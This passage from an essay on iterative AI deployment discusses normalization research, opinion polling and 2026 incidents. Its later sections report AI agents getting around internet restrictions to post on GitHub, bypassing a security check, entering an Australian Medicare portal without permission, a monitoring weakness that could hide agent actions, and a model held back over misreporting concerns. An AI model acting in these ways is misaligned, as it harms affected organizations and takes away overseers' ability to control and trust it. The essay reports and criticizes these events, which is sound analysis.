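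Part of the explanation may be that people had grown more used to cameras by 2023, after another decade around phones and video doorbells. But Meta's glasses also cost about $300 and look like ordinary Ray-Bans, whereas Glass was conspicuous. Bar staff can't easily turn away customers whose cameras they don't notice, and some people may not complain because they don't know they are on camera.

Objections have continued. When the first version went on sale in 2021, privacy regulators in Ireland and Italy questioned whether its small light was enough to alert people to a recording. In 2024 two Harvard students renewed the alarm by connecting a pair to face-search software and showing that they could identify strangers on the street. Google had banned facial recognition apps from Glass in 2013 after similar concerns. Sales don't show whether people have come to accept camera glasses, because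 they reflect only the buyers' views and the norm mainly protects everyone else. To find out, surveyors would have to tell people clearly what the glasses can do and ask the same questions they would have asked in 2014.

### What chatbots have in common with each

The two products differed in who could notice them and what those people could do about them. Anyone in the room could see Glass, and a bar owner could ban it without Google's permission. Wearers also gave up little by taking it off, because they still had their phones. News Feed was visible only inside Facebook, and Facebook alone decided whether to keep it. Members could avoid it only by leaving a site their friends used.

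Chatbots are closer to News Feed in visibility. Someone who receives an apology by email usually can't tell whether ChatGPT wrote it, so nothing prompts them to object. Teachers are an exception because they read dozens of essays on the same question and can notice when many sound alike, and they were among the first to complain. The quick resistance to Sora and Grok fits this pattern, because other people could recognize what they produced.

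People can easily refuse to use a chatbot unless their employer has built one into the office software, but they can't stop the people who write to them from using one. Schools can ban chatbots in an exam room, much as bars banned Glass, but they can't enforce a ban on using them for homework.

Chatbots fall somewhere between Facebook and Google Glass in how much people depend on them. ChatGPT users can move to a competitor without leaving their friends behind, so they can leave more easily than Facebook's members could in 2006. But attachment can keep people from switching, as it did with GPT-4o, and switching doesn't help if the competitor has copied the feature they dislike.

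The developer of a chatbot is in much the same position as Facebook was. It sets the defaults, sees the usage data, and can respond to complaints by adding a setting while keeping the feature. Meta's glasses now include an AI assistant, which makes it still harder for bystanders to refuse, because even those who notice the camera cannot know what the assistant is telling the wearer about them.

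## Experiments and surveys on whether exposure weakens objections

The normalization critique holds that people condemn a behavior less, whatever its merits, once they have seen it often or come to believe it is common. This is a causal claim, so sales and usage figures can't test it.

Seeing a behavior often and believing it is common are separate causes of weaker objections, although a popular AI product usually leads to both. A person can read about the same bizarre incident twenty times without thinking such incidents are common. She can also learn from a single statistic that most of her colleagues do something she has never seen.

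### Repeated encounters with wrongdoing

Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, tested the effects of repetition in four experiments and a pilot study with 2,587 people in total. In one experiment, 138 Americans saw six fake political headlines four times each. The researchers then told them that fact-checkers had confirmed that the next twelve headlines were all false, and showed them the same six along with six new ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' condemnation of publishing a headline averaged 66.4 for the repeated headlines and 70.4 for the new ones. They were also slightly more willing to share the repeated headlines, although they didn't think them any more accurate.

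This test separates normalization from learning. Reading a false headline for the fifth time gives nobody a new reason to think that publishing it is acceptable, so learning can't explain the lower ratings.

In an experiment with 796 people, just one earlier viewing of a headline lowered condemnation from 77.1 to 75.7. In another experiment, 296 people were not warned that the headlines were false, and familiarity lowered their condemnation of sharing them from 57.4 to 52.8. But these participants also found the familiar headlines more accurate, likable and popular, and adjusting for those judgments reduced the gap to about 2 points. When they had to choose four of the twelve headlines to pass on, they picked an average of 2.25 familiar ones and 1.75 new ones.

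Those sessions lasted minutes. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) studied repetition in conditions closer to daily life. They texted 607 Americans five headlines a day for 15 days, including false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the 16th day, participants rated how unethical eight of these wrongdoings were, along with eight they had never read about. The repeated ones scored 79.4 out of 100, and the new ones 80.9. Participants also thought the repeated reports were slightly more likely to be true.

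The standardized effect (the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person) was 0.12. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55% of people were more lenient toward the wrongdoings they had read about repeatedly, compared with the 50% expected if repetition had no effect. The effect in the experiment with 138 people was 0.26, which corresponds to about 60%. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports two laboratory experiments with similar headlines, in which repetition lowered ratings by about 3 points, roughly twice as much as in the texting study.

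Each further repetition had a smaller effect. Pillai and colleagues estimated that ratings fell by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of viewings. Each doubling, whether from 1 viewing to 2 or from 8 to 16, therefore lowers the rating by 0.80 × ln 2, or about 0.55 points. Sixteen viewings lower it by about 2.2 points compared with one. On this curve, a fall of 10 points would take more than 250,000 viewings. The experiment can't support extrapolating that far, but the estimate suggests that repetition alone doesn't make people approve of things they consider seriously wrong.

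Reduced anger seems to explain most of the effect. Participants felt less angry about the repeated wrongdoings, and people who felt less angry judged them less harshly. This correlation doesn't prove that fading anger caused the leniency. If it did, a company would benefit from waiting out a scandal even when nobody has changed their mind about the principle, because angry people are the ones who complain.

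The rating tasks in these experiments may have exaggerated the effect. To make sure participants read the headlines, the researchers had them rate each one for interest, and in some experiments for how funny or well written it was. People who have just rated a false story as entertainment may be more willing to excuse it.

### Behavior that people believe is common

When people hear that a behavior is common, they tend to conclude that it is acceptable. In *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) measured how quickly people sorted words and inferred from this that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". In later experiments, participants inferred what people ought to do from what people usually do, and vice versa. They also confused the two kinds of information when recalling it. Their own moral judgments changed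 when they learned how common a behavior was, even if the people doing it lived in another country.

In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) studied the same tendency in nine experiments. Participants watched people play a game in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to invest for the group. They always considered generosity more moral than selfishness, but judged each to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players behaved that way. Their willingness to pay to punish selfish players also depended on how common selfishness was. Andreas Olsson, who led the research, said in Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) that the growing tolerance of selfishness surprised him, and that it rests on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values".

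Inferring approval from how common a behavior is can be reasonable, because people who openly do something probably don't object to it. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six studies with 2,671 people recruited online. In five of the studies, participants judged a behavior, such as talking in a library or cheating on a test, and then judged it again after learning that either 20% or 80% of the people in the story were doing it. Those who heard 80% became more likely to think that most people would approve.

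Normalization also requires people to change their own view of the behavior. Participants' own moral judgments did change, but less than their estimates of what other people considered moral. Some people who seem to have accepted the behavior may therefore still object but think they are in the minority. They would probably complain less, and a company that counts complaints couldn't tell them apart from people who no longer object.

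Deutchman and colleagues also found that commonness had less influence on judgments of harmful acts, such as stealing a coworker's lunch, than on judgments of fairness and convention. Telling participants that a behavior was common raised their approval more than telling them it was rare lowered it. This may be partly because most of the studies used only bad behaviors, whose ratings started low and had more room to rise than to fall.

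Outside the laboratory, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday behaviors in particular situations. It found a strong correlation (0.84) between how common people thought a behavior was and how appropriate they considered it. Exposure might explain this correlation, but it could also arise because people avoid what others disapprove of. According to the abstract, norms had become more permissive overall than they were twenty years earlier, but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviors, so continued exposure to those behaviors apparently did not make everyone more tolerant of them.

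### How far the experiments apply to AI

All of these studies are about how people judge other people or companies, and the results may not carry over to AI. In Goldring and Heiphetz's *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, participants expected a character to infer that a behavior was moral if it was common in the character's own group, but not if it was common in another group. It is unclear which group a chatbot belongs to, and people may see its habits as another group's customs or as their own group's.

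Researchers could test this with the texting method. For example, they could send people reports of an assistant bringing up old conversations unprompted, then measure two weeks later whether the recipients object to this less than to an equally intrusive behavior they hadn't read about.

If effects of the same size occur with AI, they would matter mainly where opinion is divided. They could change which side has the majority on a close question, but they wouldn't make a feature acceptable if most people find it repugnant. Suppose people's ratings of how unacceptable a behavior is follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 objects. If the average fell by 1.4 points, about 2 in every 100 people would stop objecting. If it fell by 4 points, about 6 would.

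The weaker effect for harmful acts fits what happened with Grok, where millions of sexualized images did not prevent governments from imposing limits. How common a behavior is should have more influence on matters of convention, such as how familiar an assistant's tone should be or when it may mention last month's chat. People also have the fewest settled standards on these questions and would benefit most from experience. This is a problem for OpenAI's argument, because normalization is most likely to distort the result where early release is most useful for discovering norms.

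### What Americans say about AI

Opinion polls do not show Americans becoming comfortable with AI. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organization, has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 adults in the latest wave, from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The full series, from Pew Research Center, is:

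| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

ChatGPT's worldwide audience grew at least fivefold between January 2023 and April 2025. Concern about AI rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became famous, and has barely changed since. It should have fallen if exposure alone weakened objections. Jeffrey Gottfried, an associate director of research at Pew, said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2026) that Americans were increasingly using chatbots but were "still highly skeptical" of AI and its effect on society.

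Young adults have become even more worried. TechRadar, citing Pew's figures, reports that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%. Many people this age have used chatbots for relationship advice, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their concern.

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States. People in many of these countries can use the same chatbots as Americans, so something besides the products must shape how they feel, perhaps their job prospects or trust in regulators.

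These figures rule out only a crude version of the critique, that people come to like AI in general because it is everywhere. Pew's question isn't about any particular AI behavior, and Americans' worry about AI taking jobs has also grown. Someone may fear losing their job to AI and yet no longer mind that their AI assistant records everything they type. The phrase "artificial intelligence in daily life" also probably meant something different to respondents in 2021, when few people had talked to a chatbot that could write an essay.

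The trend has no control group either. Concern might have reached 60% by 2026 if people had not been getting used to AI. To test normalization, a pollster would have to ask year after year whether specific behaviors are acceptable, such as an assistant bringing up a user's health without being asked, and start before most people had encountered them.

### When objectors leave

Pew at least surveys both people who use AI and people who don't. A company that surveys only its own users can report growing approval even if nobody has changed their mind, because people who disapprove may stop using its product.

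Suppose a chatbot has 100 users when the company adds a feature, and 60 of them approve of it. Of the 40 who object, 30 leave. The next survey covers the 70 who remain, and the same 60 approve, which is 86%. Approval has risen by 26 percentage points without anyone changing their mind, though the company could attribute the rise to people getting used to the feature.

Approval among users can rise even while opinion turns against the feature. Suppose that 6 of the original 60 supporters come to dislike it but stay because switching is a nuisance. The remaining 70 users now include 54 supporters and 16 objectors, so approval is 77%. That is 17 points higher than in the first survey, although everyone who changed their mind turned against the feature.

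New users make this worse, because people tend to join services whose features they already like. If 30 new users who all approve replace the objectors who left in the original example, the chatbot has 100 users again and an approval rate of 90%.

The remedy is to survey the same people each time, including those who have stopped using the product. This is expensive, but the company can usually contact former users because it has their email addresses. Stutzman and colleagues could see the effect of Facebook's defaults because they had followed the same people's profiles for years.

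Selection also complicates comparisons between people with more and less contact with AI. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts may be more optimistic because they know much more about AI or because they have got used to it. They may also have chosen the field because they were already optimistic, in which case contact would not explain the gap.

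### Adaptive preferences

Even people who have really changed their minds may not have done so for good reasons. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people's wants adjust to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive. The fox's wants change without its intending or noticing it, which relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach.

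Elster's idea suggests that people's satisfaction with an arrangement doesn't prove it is good, because the arrangement may have produced the satisfaction. If every good assistant remembers everything, a user who once wanted one that forgets may decide that forgetting would be useless. She would then sincerely say in a survey that she likes constant memory, and the company would have no reason to build an assistant that forgets.

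Defenders of early release reply, with good reason, that experience is supposed to change preferences. Someone who disliked the idea of an assistant with a memory may find that it saves her from explaining her allergies every time she asks for a recipe. It would be unreasonable to count only the opinion she held before she knew this. Calling her new preference adaptive can also be condescending, because it lets a critic dismiss every satisfied user as someone who has merely learned to want what is available.

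Elster distinguishes resignation from learning by asking what happens when the options change back. A preference that adapted to a lack of alternatives should weaken once a real alternative appears, but someone who has learned a fact still knows it when she has more choices. The company could offer the user an assistant that forgets and is otherwise just as good. If she switches and is relieved, she had probably resigned herself to the memory, but if she tries both and keeps the one that remembers, she has probably learned that she likes it. Neither option should be preselected, because she might then stay out of inertia.

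Her reasons are also evidence. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory in which moral norms change because of arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. If arguments like these are changing people's minds about a chatbot's memory, users should be able to repeat them, and people who have never used the chatbot should find some of them persuasive, whereas "You get used to it" would not persuade them.

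Asking people to think harder might also separate familiarity from learning, but the evidence is inconclusive. In a study of 761 participants, Effron and Raj told some to go with their first instinct and others to deliberate and type two reasons before judging each headline. Familiarity lowered condemnation by 2.8 points in the instinctive group and 1.4 points in the deliberating group. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers excluded headlines that participants had mistaken for true.

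A better test would vary the quality of the product. Researchers could randomly assign people to use one of two assistants for several months, one whose memory works well and one that sometimes brings up private matters at bad moments. If familiarity alone drives acceptance, both groups should become more accepting, but if people are learning from experience, approval should rise for the good assistant and fall for the bad one.

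Such a test would work only for flaws that users can notice. In the experiments on flattery, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them and often considered it objective, so months of use might have increased their trust in it. Researchers would also have to compare what participants believed about their assistant with what it had done.

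## Autonomous agents and restricted release in 2026

Researchers can give people an assistant and observe how they use it for months only if its mistakes are tolerable. OpenAI's case for early release depends on the same condition. In 2023, it argued that people should work out what they want from AI while the stakes were relatively low. In the same statement, it promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing its systems shifted. These dangers included helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race.

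By 2026 OpenAI was building agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using websites. An agent acts directly, unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it. Several of OpenAI's agents intruded on other organizations' computers while the company was still training or testing them.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use of it in-house. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what went wrong.

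Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to report its results only on OpenAI's internal chat. It spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it off the outside internet, then posted its results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as the contest's rules told entrants to do. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself, and got around a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

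OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior, so the company paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and made it easier for employees to inspect the model's work. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result isn't. When OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company then restored limited internal access.

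OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". I agree as far as developer learning is concerned, because OpenAI started small, watched closely, stopped when something went wrong and fixed the problem before giving more people access. This was more careful than its launch of ChatGPT.

But the people who learned from this all worked for OpenAI, as did the people who decided what counted as fixed. OpenAI judged every action that its new safeguards missed to be low severity. In one case, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources for no good reason. That may have been trivial in context, but outsiders have only OpenAI's summary to go on.

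The public had one brief contact with the model, when it disobeyed its instructions and posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of those entries. The contestants learned a useful training method from the post, but not much about how an agent should behave.

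### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI published that report, it didn't yet know that another of its experiments had gone wrong in Australia about a month earlier. During training and evaluation, an internal model without the usual safeguards was researching how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

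The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and also wrote files, according to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

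Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November show how slowly the news traveled. These dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which gives them in Australian time:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
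| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days after finding the breach to tell the agency, and the government took another two weeks to tell Australians. OpenAI's first account was also wrong about credentials. In its email, quoted by Information Age, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the statement at the end of September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

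OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

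OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' July hack of Hugging Face, the model distributor, led it to review older training runs. It has since told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The July report had said that OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of safeguards after it restored access to the long-running model. That claim may well be true, but it covered one model in one setting, and a company can't learn from problems in deployment that it doesn't notice.

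### Norms for behavior that nobody saw

It was already clear before the Medicare incident that an agent should not enter parts of a government computer system without permission, and the Australian government is considering whether the intrusion broke existing laws. A developer's obligations to people affected by a system it hasn't released were less clear. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and should have talked to more people about it.

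The hearing helped to establish a norm for how soon companies should report breaches. Kwon accepted that it was "better to inform even with partial information", and said OpenAI had reported another hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have reported a breach within days at most. The government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI supports. So people can still form norms after learning of an incident months late, at least when a parliament can question the company in public. However, this norm applies to companies and doesn't settle how an agent itself should behave.

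The less dramatic Australian incidents raise more interesting questions. OpenAI's agents also obtained survey statistics from Victoria's health department, and the company says it is unclear whether the material should have been accessible. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an agent sent to do research should take information that a website exposes by mistake, or keep trying after a website turns it away. Watching agents at work might help them decide, but Australians got only a few sentences about each incident, written by the company responsible.

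When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, users could compare hundreds of examples within a weekend and see the correction within days. The delay over the Medicare breach prevented people from doing either. An August 2026 survey by JWS Research found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times. Respondents could not have taken the breach into account, although OpenAI's security team already had a record of it for much of that month.

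### Astra and the September pause

On 2 September Altman warned in an interview with Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He asked people to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were coming. A year earlier he had defended Sora 2 by arguing that people only pay attention to technology they can use.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, the next day. The company had designated it as the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own risk framework. It therefore limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is a staged release like GPT-2's, but access depends on the type of use as well as the audience. The restriction is easy to defend, because people can form opinions about cyberattacks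 without having the tools to carry them out. However, the public can learn from experience only how Astra behaves in permitted uses, such as office work, and has to rely on others to learn about the cyber capabilities that worried OpenAI.

Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to find and fix weaknesses in its defenses, then resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October.

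METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

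OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model kept to users' limits, got authorization for its actions and accurately reported what it had done, according to *Sam Altman spune că lumea trebuie să accepte și efectele negative*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech. The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the flattery episode to let behavior problems block a launch, and it is good evidence that the company can hold back a valuable product. However, OpenAI set and applied the standard before any customer could react, and it remains free to release a corrected version later.

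These decisions share an assumption that Altman spelled out in a September statement on slowing AI development. According to The Free Press Journal, he said that AI companies' earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with deploying finished models, and that the focus now had to shift to developing and testing models safely. OpenAI has long reviewed the safety of its models before release. It now also writes a safety case, an argument that the risks are under control, before training runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable.

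This is a large concession, although Altman didn't present it as one. OpenAI's argument from low stakes assumes that outsiders become exposed to a system's mistakes when it is released, but Services Australia was exposed to a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Limits tied to capability

Two essays in November went further. On the 22nd, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on a common measure of progress and on limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor their models better. His measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out. It shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen.

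A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The recent model began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

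He expects more "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks models will become harder to audit and more aware of when developers are testing them.

Perplexity has obvious problems as a basis for rules, and Pachocki lists several himself. Laboratories use different test data, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he also set no first limit and no date. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of OpenAI, welcomed the measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as a good candidate for tracking progress, and thanked the company for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

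On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it.

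In 2023 OpenAI wrote that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable. The new statement treats refusal as a possible outcome, though it concerns superintelligence rather than AGI, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. It is less clear who could insist on refusal. Altman and Brockman wrote that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and Altman added on X that it would have to decide "soon", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. InfoCom also reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures.

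### How much harm to accept

Altman has changed his argument for broad access. In an October interview with Politico, quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*, he said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for people's freedom to use it. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he would not restrict access in exchange for a guarantee against large-scale hacking and fraud. He called catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI, unacceptable. He also rejected letting a single laboratory have the most powerful models and decide who may use them.

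Altman has a point, because society accepts car accidents and online fraud for the sake of cars and the internet, and concentrating AI in a few hands would also be dangerous. But the argument has changed since 2023, when it was that early mistakes would do little harm. Now it is that some mistakes will do serious harm and that people should accept this, including people who never agreed to take part.

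Altman's distinction also requires someone to know, before a system is released or even trained, whether its worst failure would be bad or catastrophic. OpenAI originally argued that nobody can foresee such things, and Pachocki still says that capabilities arrive unpredictably. OpenAI therefore can't rely on the distinction unless it leaves a wide margin for error.

### The dispute over gradual progress

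Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's 2025 account of its safety philosophy, arguing that learning from the current system assumes gradual progress. If the next system differs in some important way, lessons from the current one may not apply, and developers may feel safer than they are.

Pachocki's essay supports this objection more than anything critics had offered in 2025, because it shows that steady improvement can still surprise people. Perplexity fell gradually, but the model's mathematical ability seemed to OpenAI's own researchers to arrive all at once. Similarly, the long-running model's predecessors gave up when they met a restriction, so employees who had used them for years had little reason to expect a model that kept trying.

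OpenAI can reply that this is why it begins with limited use. It found the new behavior and stopped the model before giving more people access. This reply works as long as everybody can recover from the first surprise. They could recover from the unwanted post on GitHub and, as far as anyone knows, from the Medicare breach. The argument gets weaker as agents become more capable, and the people who could test it are also the ones who would be harmed if it failed.

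Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. They argue that society would therefore have time to adapt even to a sudden gain in capability. They favor building resilience, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, over attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They think such attempts would create new points of failure.

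The Medicare case partly supports them. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites. The portal was already vulnerable before OpenAI's agent found the weakness, and better defenses would also protect it from criminals.

But the slow spread of AI did not protect Services Australia, because OpenAI's model could affect the agency without the agency adopting it or even knowing it existed. Resilience also depends on defenders hearing about attacks, and in this case the email telling them took at least 29 days to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about how long it takes a hospital or a court to reorganize around AI, but their argument applies less well to agents that can reach any website from a laboratory in California.

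### What remains of iterative deployment

OpenAI has narrowed the strategy. It still defends broad access, and Astra is available to ordinary customers for most purposes. But it now gives its own staff or a small group of testers access to its riskiest systems and capabilities first, and releases them to the public later or not at all. OpenAI still calls this iterative deployment, and the July report applies the term to a model that no customer had used.

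OpenAI can fairly say that it is keeping its 2023 promise to change its plans. It has restricted one model, shelved another and interrupted its own training at some cost. In the April 2026 principles, Altman also warned of periods when OpenAI would have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further". But nobody outside OpenAI decided when the balance between deployment's benefits and risks had shifted, and the company acted mostly on its own tests and incidents. The clearest exception is its change to how it reports breaches, made after Australia's government objected.

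Developers can still learn a great deal from their own employees and a few testers under restricted release, but norm discovery has suffered because it needs the public. The November essay tries to restore the public's role by proposing that society decide how capable AI should become. Under the old approach, people were supposed to judge a system after encountering it and correct what they disliked. Under this proposal, they would have to judge it before anyone builds it, with no experience of anything like it, which is much closer to what OpenAI called "planning in a vacuum" in 2023. Raising the limit one threshold at a time would make this easier, because people could learn from each system before allowing the next. That would still be iterative, provided that somebody other than the developer could refuse to raise the limit.
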